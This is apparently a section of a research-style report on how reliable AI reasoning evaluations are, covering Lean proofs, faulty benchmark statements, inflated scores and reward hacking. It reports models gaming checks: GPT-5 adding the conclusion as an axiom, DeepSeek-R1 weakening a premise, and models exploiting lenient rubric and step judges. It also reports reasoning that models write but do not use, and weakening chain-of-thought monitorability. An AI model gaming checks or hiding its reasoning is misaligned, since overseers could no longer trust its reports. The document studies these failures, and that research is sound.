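Bourigault and colleagues define a question's "proved coverage" as the share of its 32 solutions whose answer Lean proved, whereas coverage (C) is a share of all attempts or questions. They also use "proved coverage" for the share of questions with any proof, which is C. If Lean proved more than one answer to a question, they took the most common one.

| Proved coverage within the question | Questions | Questions with a proof | Proved answer correct |
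|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

The proved answer was right 96% of the time when proved coverage was high and 20% of the time when it was low. The 20% is based on ten questions, two of which were answered correctly, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, which is still far below 96%.

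If any proof counts as the approved route, coverage is 28%, conditional accuracy is 86% and joint accuracy is 24%. An evaluator who reported only the last row could claim 96% accuracy after dropping 78% of the questions.

The difference between the rows is also weaker evidence about Lean than it might seem. When proved coverage was 75% or more, at least three quarters of the solutions usually agreed on the proved answer, and an answer with that much agreement is probably right even without a proof. When coverage was under 25%, the proved answer was always a minority answer. One question asked for the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in a parabola. The correct answer, 16√3, appeared in 88% of the solutions, but the formalizer's statements of it were not well formed. A single solution gave 16, which the formalizer stated as 16 = 16, and Lean proved that statement.

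On held-out questions, majority voting was right 91.0% of the time. Replacing the majority answer with one proved in Lean, wherever one existed, lowered this to 89.1%. A filter that used only the solver's confidence accepted 89% of the questions and was right on 97% of those.

Proofs would be more useful on questions where the solver is unreliable, but fewer answers were proved on those questions. From the easiest questions to the hardest, average proved coverage fell from 44% to 16%, and the accuracy of proved answers fell from 100% to 74%. On a separate set of competition problems, where majority voting was right only 40% of the time, Lean proved an answer for about 11% of the questions.

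### Two ways to certify a threshold

Bourigault and colleagues then built a rule for deciding when to accept a proved answer. It sets three minimums:

- Typed coverage, the share of solutions whose answer at least got a well-formed statement.
- Proved coverage.
- The margin, which is the share of solutions giving the proved answer minus the share giving its most common unproved rival.

The rule also gives no answer if Lean has proved two conflicting answers to the same question, which is usually a sign of a bad translation. In the triangle question the margin was −84 points, so any sensible minimum margin excludes the answer 16.

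Each minimum has five possible values, which gives 125 rules to choose from. The target was an error rate of at most 15% among accepted answers, with 95% confidence. Two procedures check this with the Clopper-Pearson bound. The stricter one, a Bonferroni correction, tests all 125 rules on the same 151 calibration questions and divides the 5% chance of failure among the rules. The other picks one rule using 76 separate development questions, then tests only that rule on the calibration questions and allows it the full 5% chance of failure.

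The choice matters a great deal when proofs are scarce. With no errors at all, the strict test needs 49 accepted answers and the single test needs 19. Only about 42 of the 151 calibration questions had a proof, so on a typical split the strict test would have failed even if every proved answer had been right. Bourigault and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the same records, with three formalizers:

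| Formalizer | Questions with a proof | Splits certified, all 125 rules tested | Splits certified, one rule tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Goedel-Prover-V2-8B is about the same size as the original formalizer, but its developers trained it to prove theorems in Lean. With it, the certified rules accepted answers to about 48% of the held-out questions, and 98% of the accepted answers were correct. At that acceptance rate, each calibration set has roughly 72 accepted answers, enough to pass the strict test with one error but not two.

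This shows that a guarantee is possible once the formalizer produces enough proofs, but not that the guarantee is worth having on these questions. The confidence filter accepted answers to nearly twice as many questions at almost the same accuracy, and its upper error bound on held-out questions averaged 6.8%, well below the 15% target. The certificate's arithmetic doesn't require Lean, so a developer could certify the confidence filter in the same way. On the harder competition problems, where the filter would have less information to use, neither method certified any rule at a 10% target.

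The guarantee also covers only whether accepted answers match the key. A correct answer with a meaningless proof counts as a success.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Statement fidelity, whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, is the part of the route that the kernel can't check. Bourigault and colleagues used an automatic test to sort 314 proved statements from the main run. About 40% were true arithmetic facts, 33% were other true statements (such as claims that a number with certain properties exists), and 23% were empty identities like 16 = 16. The formalizer's instructions had explicitly forbidden these.

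One annotator compared 45 of the statements with their questions. All six arithmetic facts in this sample were faithful, but none of the six statements of the second kind were. For a question whose answer was 129, for example, the formalizer had written that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Weighting these results by how common each kind was, Bourigault and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the proofs were faithful. This estimate is rough because the sample had only six examples of each of the two largest kinds, but the empty identities alone rule out nearly a quarter of the proofs.

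Bourigault and colleagues report no such audit for the better formalizer. Its higher coverage could partly come from statements that leave out more of the problem and are therefore easier to prove. The 32-billion-parameter version wrote well-formed statements about as often, but the tactics proved only 347 answers instead of 493. They take this as evidence that specialised training matters more than size. It could also mean that the larger model states the problem more fully, which leaves the tactics more to prove.

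### Benchmarks with faulty statements

Many tests of theorem-proving models avoid the formalizer by supplying the Lean statements ready-made. Their scores then depend on whoever wrote those statements.

Some translation mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean treats 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 as 0, to keep every expression defined. A translator who forgets this can change a problem without warning. Other mistakes are omissions, such as leaving out a condition or half of a two-part question. A translator can also write contradictory assumptions, which give the theorem a trivial proof because anything follows from a contradiction.

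Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and confirmed 398 defects mechanically, for example by finding numbers for which a "theorem" is false. However, the 398 includes the same problem more than once if it appears in several variants, and 199 of the defects are uses of an axiom or placeholder in a single benchmark, ProverBench.

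In another way the count is far too low, because software can confirm only the crudest mistakes. It confirmed five defects in the original version of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. *Ground False* (2026), an audit that combined Lean checks, a judge model and human review, found 204 unfaithful statements among 367 from ProofNet, or 56%. Of these, 104 were mathematically false, so even a perfect prover could not have scored above 72% on that set. The same procedure found that 4.8% to 60% of the statements in six other benchmarks were unfaithful, so the curators' care evidently makes a large difference.

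False statements lower scores, and weakened ones raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that were impossible to prove and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing weakened ProofNet statements lowered the pass rates. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, and their effects can partly cancel, leaving a plausible-looking score that doesn't measure skill very well.

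Better automatic checks exist, but they reject many correct statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines judge models with two mechanical tests. One evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. The other replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. On a set of statements about special functions, 4.8% of those that passed all the checks were wrong, compared with 15.7% for a single judge model. But the combined checks rejected 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the single judge. The trade-off between coverage and conditional accuracy therefore applies to checking translations too.

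### Why 97% and 69% made 36%

Errors in translation and proof search are hard to see when researchers measure the two stages separately. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) measured them together on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems stated both in words and in Lean. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for translating the problems and 69% for proving the Lean versions. If the stages were independent, a system that started from the words should solve about 67%. The paper reports about 36% for the best combination of translator and prover, counting only proofs of the problem that was set.

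The 97% figure was one cause. A language model had graded those translations, and when Lean experts graded them, they found about 66% correct. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the experts graded only the first translation that compiled, while the system had 128 attempts at each problem. When the system had one attempt, the model graded slightly more harshly than the experts. With many attempts at each problem, a lenient grade on any one of them may be enough to produce a very high score.

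The other cause was that the 69% was measured on miniF2F's Lean statements, many of which were easier than the problems in words. A prover that did well on them therefore struggled with accurate translations. On 36 problems that the benchmark had drastically simplified, the strongest prover's success rate fell from 86% to 53% after Ospanov and colleagues restored the original difficulty.

"miniF2F-Lean Revisited" reports discrepancies between the informal and formal statements of more than half of the problems in the miniF2F benchmark, and provides corrected versions. Its summary gives a score of 36%, but the full results include a higher score from a different translator and a newer prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. This pair produced a proof for 77.5% of the original test problems, but only 49.2% were proofs of the right problem. On the corrected test set, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Since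 the translator and prover had not changed, most of the original 28-point gap apparently came from the way the benchmark stated its problems.

### What newer translators get right

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared translators on 227 statements from university textbooks, accepting a translation if it was well formed and two judge models both found it faithful. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and test its code in Lean, wrote well-formed statements for 87.2% of the problems, but the judges accepted its translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers read all 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

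Lean's feedback produced most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain failed the judges' test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean reports no errors can easily remove part of the problem.

Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better without any tools. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. It rejected 54 well-formed translations by the newer models, but a further review found only four of these to be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. But in nine cases Lean proved that two translations were equivalent although the judge had graded them differently, so the error was probably the judge's.

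On textbook statements, the best translators of late 2026 make few errors that these judges can detect, but the judges do miss some. After their own checks raised flags, Mei and Douglas had an expert review statements labelled correct in the data from *Beyond Compilation*, and found 61 with defects in the translation or the source.

### Whether models bend the statement to get a proof

A bad translation can be a simple mistake, but a model scored on its proofs could also change the statement until it becomes provable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this. It counted a translation error as gaming if the error allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have, regardless of what caused the error.

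The study used 303 logic problems, each with a few premises in English and a conclusion that might follow from them. The model had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, which gave it a lot of freedom because Lean's kernel accepts any axiom.

When the models wrote the axioms, statement and proof in one go, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models' definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove a wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. Of the 124 wrong answers with accepted proofs, 95 had faithful translations. Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough did seem to have some effect, though the numbers are small. Translations were unfaithful for 17 of the 49 such answers given with the hint, compared with 12 of the 75 given without it.

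Splitting the work into two stages made things worse. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement, and then had to prove the statement without changing either. GPT-5 added an axiom in 107 of 909 runs, usually after an earlier proof attempt had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but some of its translations were already wrong in the first stage.

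In one problem, the premises include that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a link between Tokyo and those Olympics, which is missing from the premises. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, after writing in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which matched the answer key.

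Software can catch GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after, but not DeepSeek-R1's, because its axioms stayed the same. The judge model also missed DeepSeek-R1's change. Since Kim and colleagues relied on that judge and checked only a sample of the correct answers, there may be more unfaithful translations than they found.

### Famous theorems and their statements

A pipeline that handles hundreds of answers produces hundreds of statements that nobody reads, whereas a famous theorem has one main statement that specialists have a strong reason to read. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, along with a proof in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the argument. Specialists can confirm the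 result without understanding it. They need to check that the Lean statement and the definitions behind it express the conjecture, and that the proof adds no axioms of its own, which is much less work than following the proof.

Someone still has to read the formal statements. The Unique Games proof was part of a release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code, according to Xena. The post argues that AI-generated Lean code is informative only after certain tests, and that as of November nobody had run them systematically on the release. Reading one famous statement is easy to organise, but reading more than 300 brings back some of the problems of a bulk pipeline.

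Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, the published argument for it may be unsound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined another of OpenAI's results, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof written in English. If the Lean statement is faithful, the theorem still holds, because any valid proof is enough. But if they are right, the Lean proof is no evidence for the steps in the English proof.

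Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that this task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The result concerns all possible texts, so an expert may still be able to settle what one theorem means. But it suggests that an evaluator who wants to score a model's written reasoning can't rely on Lean alone. Someone would have to compare the written and formal proofs step by step and decide whether they make the same argument.

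## How the score can rise without better reasoning

An approved-route score can rise while the model stays the same, because it depends on which attempts evaluators count, how many tries they allow and what they do with unreadable outputs. Evaluators have to make these decisions even if they compare every written proof with its formal version, step by step. Training can also raise the score by teaching a model what the checker accepts, and a model can pass by writing out a derivation that it never used.

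### Choices that move the score

Suppose a benchmark has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. A model follows the approved route on 540 of the easy questions and gets 513 of those right. It follows the route on 200 of the hard ones and gets 120 of those right. Its developer then makes it decline every hard question.

| | Answers everything | Declines hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| On the route | 740 | 540 |
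| Correct and on the route | 633 | 513 |
| Coverage (C) | 74% | 54% |
| Conditional accuracy (Q) | 85.5% | 95% |
| Joint accuracy (J) | 63.3% | 51.3% |

Conditional accuracy rises by 9.5 points and joint accuracy falls by 12, although the model reasons exactly as before. This can happen by accident when a model tends to leave the approved route on hard questions, but a developer can also cause it deliberately with only a rough guess at which questions are hard.

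Declining hard questions can still be the right decision. Of the hard answers that followed the route, 60% were correct, so declining them raises the score under the rule U = C × (Q − τ) whenever τ is above 0.6, meaning that one mistake does more harm than 1.5 right answers do good. The change is misleading only when the developer presents the 95% as an improvement in reasoning.

Dropping unreadable outputs can also raise the score. In one test in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), between 510 and 591 of the 600 outputs in each run contained an answer letter, and the main score uses only those. The filter makes sense there because the measurement is taken from the network at the answer letter. But if an accuracy score used the same filter, a model could score 80% on 510 outputs while answering only 68% of all 600 correctly.

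Retries also raise joint accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues allowed their proof-step pipeline more retries, joint accuracy almost doubled, from about 12% to 23%, even though conditional accuracy fell. Many of the early failures were clerical, so the retries partly fixed a real problem, but the model was no better at science. With unlimited retries, a checker that makes random mistakes will eventually pass almost anything. If it passes 5% of unsound solutions, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never reasons soundly will get at least one of 50 solutions past it on 92% of questions.

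An evaluator who sets the checker's strictness after seeing the results can pick the setting that gives the best headline score. In Cochran's data on grade-school maths, conditional accuracy is highest at the strictest setting, while joint accuracy is highest with the check switched off. Loosening a checker can never lower joint accuracy, because it only adds accepted answers.

The list of approved routes can also favour one system. Schabert and Peters reported that each of their delivery methods looked better under the tool list derived from its own runs. A researcher who preferred one method could have reported only the result that favoured it.

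### Rules fixed before the run

Evaluators can correct for dropped outputs by using a fixed denominator, which counts every attempt the model started and treats crashes, refusals and unreadable answers as failures. But the score then partly measures formatting, so it can rise without better reasoning. This happened in Kim and Choi's tests when a new prompt made more of the Nemotron model's outputs readable. Listing unreadable outputs separately shows how much of a gain comes from more outputs being readable. A fixed denominator also can't reveal questions that someone removed before the run.

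When joint accuracy is the headline figure, a model gains nothing by declining a question, because a declined question can never raise the score. But this also discourages sensible caution, and lenient checkers and extra attempts can raise the score. An evaluator who uses joint accuracy therefore needs to set the threshold and the number of attempts in advance, using questions that aren't in the test.

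A threshold set in advance can still be poorly chosen. Requiring half of the expected tools, for example, may be too few for one office procedure and too many for another. Setting the threshold early also doesn't protect a public benchmark for long, because developers who test version after version on the same questions will gradually tune their systems to those questions, even if every run obeys the rules.

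The best protection for the list of routes is to take it from a source independent of all the systems under test. Schabert and Peters found this hard to arrange.

None of these rules helps much if the developer has trained the model on the check itself.

### Rewarding the move or the analysis

Chess is convenient for studying such training because software can check both a move and the reasons given for it. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters to find the best move in a position. They first fine-tuned both on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. For each of the top three moves, an analysis gives any captures or checks, a likely continuation and the chance of winning. It then names the best move. The fixed layout lets simple software pick out each claim and compare it with the rules or the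 output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

They then continued with reinforcement learning in two versions. The answer-only version rewarded the format and the quality of the chosen move, which a small pretrained network estimated as a probability of winning. The combined version also rewarded the analysis:

Total reward = format + move quality + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

Each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, such as captures or win rates, and λ sets how much the analysis counts. The weights w add up to 1 and shift during training towards the kinds of claim with the most remaining errors, so that easy claims don't dominate the reward.

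In the results, the win-rate error is the average difference between the model's stated chance of winning and Stockfish's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model recommends the move with the highest win rate in its own analysis.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
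| Qwen3-8B | + answer-only reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | + combined reward | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | + answer-only reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | + combined reward | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Answer-only training more than doubled the share of best moves but made the analysis much worse. The Llama-based model contradicted its own win rates in almost 70% of positions. Qwen3-8B discussed an average of 1.65 different moves per position, down from 2.20, often because it repeated the same one. The combined reward kept the improvement in moves and left both models' analyses better than before reinforcement learning.

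If the approved route requires the chosen move to match the model's own analysis, the Llama-based model's joint accuracy after answer-only training could be at most 31.2%, its coverage, even though its raw accuracy is 54.1%. After the combined training, joint accuracy would be at least 53%, although raw accuracy is about the same as after answer-only training.

The study repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. Answer-only training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched their own working fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With the combined reward, accuracy was 76.3% and the share of matching solutions was 88.9%. The paper's results also show that answer-only training slightly improved the arithmetic in individual steps, from 63.8% correct to 65.8%, although its abstract reports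 that the training harmed it. With the combined reward, the arithmetic was 90.5% correct.

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning, which seems to conflict with these results. Their argument assumes that sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. In the chess experiments, the combined reward produced far better analyses but almost the same moves, which suggests that the models mostly didn't find their moves through the written analysis. In that case, an answer-only reward does nothing to make the analysis more accurate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, offers a conjecture about why models take shortcuts: if only the final answer earns a reward, guessing an answer and checking it always beats giving up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching.

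The token limit also affected what the models wrote. When Kim and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on moves alone, without the fine-tuning, a limit of 2,048 tokens often led to long lists of legal moves with little analysis. A limit of 1,024 led to traces of about 200 tokens and similar accuracy. Fine-tuning data also affect the reasoning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, another chess study, a model first trained to predict only the best move produced reasoning that was unfaithful to its final answer, while one trained to predict a whole line of moves produced faithful reasoning.

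The combined reward's success should be discounted somewhat, because the reasoning measures largely test the same claims that it rewarded. In a more independent test, Kim and colleagues had three judge models rate analyses from checkpoints with equal move accuracy. On a five-point scale, the two models scored 3.4 and 3.3 with the combined reward, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 with answer-only training. But the answer-only models in this comparison had never learned the tidy layout, and the judges rated clarity and fluency along with content. Relevance, which depends more on the position itself, improved by only 0.4 and 0.6 points.

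### Learning to please a judge

Few tasks have an equivalent of Stockfish. For the rest, developers who want to reward reasoning usually rely on a second model to score each step or to mark the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The model being trained then learns the second model's mistakes too.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with one judge supplying the reward. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

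With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science ones. The reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at iteration 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by iteration 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

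The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria for the original model's medical answers. Those answers had not been optimised for the judge, and training shifted the answers towards the cases it got wrong. It accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic as enough. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

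Judges that score individual steps have the same weakness. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only the scores of step-level reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of the answers were right. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. A model this small would do badly on these problems anyway, so the low accuracy matters less than its failure to improve as the scores approached the maximum. One reward model favoured elaborate but flawed solutions, while the other favoured minimal ones that avoided mistakes by stating almost nothing. In a separate test, the second reward model's scores barely changed when the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question.

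The same pattern appears in other settings. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that raised their reward by changing the number of steps rather than their quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of problems in training agents, reports a run in which the reward for good-looking behaviour was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

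An approved-route score can rise because training makes unsound reasoning more likely to pass the checker. Suppose half of a model's correct answers have sound reasoning, and the checker passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. It passes 60% of the correct answers overall. If training raises the pass rate for unsound reasoning to 70%, the checker passes 80% of the correct answers. Joint accuracy rises by a third, but still only half of the correct answers have sound reasoning. Neither a fixed denominator nor a preset threshold would reveal this.

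### A checker kept out of training

The main safeguard is a second checker whose verdicts never reach the model during training, such as the panel in the rubric study. If the training checker's score keeps rising and the second checker's doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the training checker. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found an even clearer signal with a stronger judge from a different model family. That judge's score rose, peaked and then declined while the training judge's score kept improving. The paper points out that a constant bias in a judge would shift the curve up or down but would not bend it downwards. As a remedy, it proposes hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model's target keeps changing.

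A second checker costs money because a panel has to mark every criterion again. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal that uses only the trained model. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four training runs, this signal peaked within 100 iterations of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

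Neither method tests the rubric itself. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but the judges without a rubric rated them lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. A second checker that uses the same incomplete rubric will miss the same faults. It also stops being independent once a developer uses its scores to decide which version to release, because that decision, like training on the scores, favours versions the checker overrates.

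A judge may be unnecessary where software can verify the steps. *Beyond Outcome Verification*, by Pronesti, Belz and Hou, proposes using software for structured reasoning because neural judges bring bias and reward hacking. The chess study also used software, but its checker can read only claims in the layout the models were taught. Neither a program nor a judge can establish from the text that the model used the steps it wrote.

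### Working that a model writes but doesn't use

Long multiplication allows a direct test of this. Hong and colleagues had models multiply two-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 39 × 44, a model writes the partial products 156 and 1,560, adds them and answers 1,716. The researchers changed one partial product by up to 9 before the model wrote the sum, then let it continue. If 156 becomes 159 and the model writes 1,719, it calculated the sum from the written numbers. If it still writes 1,716, it probably recalled the answer. They changed each partial product in a separate trial and counted the model as computing if its sum reflected the change in either trial.

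They compared this with the working itself, which they called coherent if the two partial products added up to the stated answer:

| Model | Correct answers | Coherent working | Coherent working, but answer recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 20.1% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.9% | 70.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 82.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 82.3% | 40.3% |

A checker that reads only the text would pass about 82% of the outputs from either Qwen model. The smaller model recalled the answer in 29% of those passes, and the larger model, Qwen3-14B, did so in 49%. If the approved route required the model to use its working, coverage for Qwen3-14B would drop from 82% to 42%. The larger model is more accurate but relies less on what it writes, although two sizes on one task don't establish a trend.

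Hong and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations just before it writes the sum, to predict whether the model was computing or recalling. The edit test does not use the answer key, but a probe might only detect whether the answer is likely to be right, since a model may well recall the products it knows best. To check this, they compared two groups of answers. In the first, the model had added its written numbers but got a wrong answer because a partial product was wrong. In the second, it had recalled the right answer. A probe that only detected correctness would score the first group lower for computing, but the first group scored higher on average, at 0.585 against 0.340 for Qwen3-8B and 0.595 against 0.496 for Gemma. The probe therefore responds to more than correctness, though for Gemma the separation is weak.

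A second method, which measures whether the network attends to the partial products while writing the sum, gives less support. It agreed with the edit test on 65% to 78% of the problems. For Qwen3-8B the agreement was 65%, about the same as if every answer had been labelled "computed", because the edit test labelled 66% of them that way.

The edit test probably overstates recall somewhat. A model that corrected the wrong partial product without writing the correction down would also write 1,716, which would be good reasoning. The test also counts any sum that matches neither edit as recall, including failed attempts to add the altered numbers. Still, it is better evidence of whether a model uses its written steps than Pan and Pan's experiment with edited puzzles, because it changes the model's own working partway through instead of giving it a new puzzle in a new prompt.

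Training can change how much a model uses its working. Hong and colleagues rewarded models for right answers and for agreement between the working and the probe's verdict. The best method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multiplication from 76.3% to 84.7%. Rewarding accuracy alone left agreement near or below its starting level, just as answer-only training did not improve the analyses in chess.

A model trained on a probe's verdicts might only learn to satisfy the probe, so the researchers edited partial products again as a second check. On the problems where agreement had improved, an edit changed the model's output 72% of the time, up from 29% before training. Selecting problems that had improved exaggerates the rise, but the rate also rose by a smaller amount across the whole test set.

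Accuracy scores don't reliably expose unused reasoning. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step and the final answer depend on earlier text that doesn't logically support them. On maths and multi-step questions, this dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. Angdembay and colleagues had found that most unfaithful solutions had wrong answers, but they relied on human labels of the text, while Liu and colleagues measured the model's behaviour.

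Frontier models may not need the written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The equivalent figure for earlier models was at most 6 minutes. If such a model gives only its answer, the attempt fails any check on the derivation, so coverage falls while raw accuracy holds up or rises. If the prompt requires a derivation, the model can supply one that it didn't need. Coverage then stays high, but passing the check reveals less about how the model reached the answer.

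The trend will probably continue. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without written steps. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

This particularly undermines the "coverage" measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), in which a judge model rated whether the written reasoning contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Coverage in this sense is a property of each text, not a share of attempts. Five models scored between 95% and 99%. The measure uses only correct answers and assumes that the tasks are too hard to solve without written reasoning, so that whatever the model wrote was part of how it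 reached the answer. As models solve harder problems without writing anything down, fewer tasks satisfy that assumption.

The measure can also reward an empty explanation. On multiple-choice questions, a model gets full marks if its explanation is that it guessed at random, because this is a transparent account of its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues recognise that a model could use this to hide bad reasoning, and recommend checking that such explanations are rare.

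Edit tests are of limited use on harder problems. Changing one digit in a multiplication has exactly one correct consequence, but changing a step in a legal argument or a medical diagnosis rarely does. The evaluator also needs to be able to edit the model's working and have the model continue from there, which is impossible if the model writes no working.
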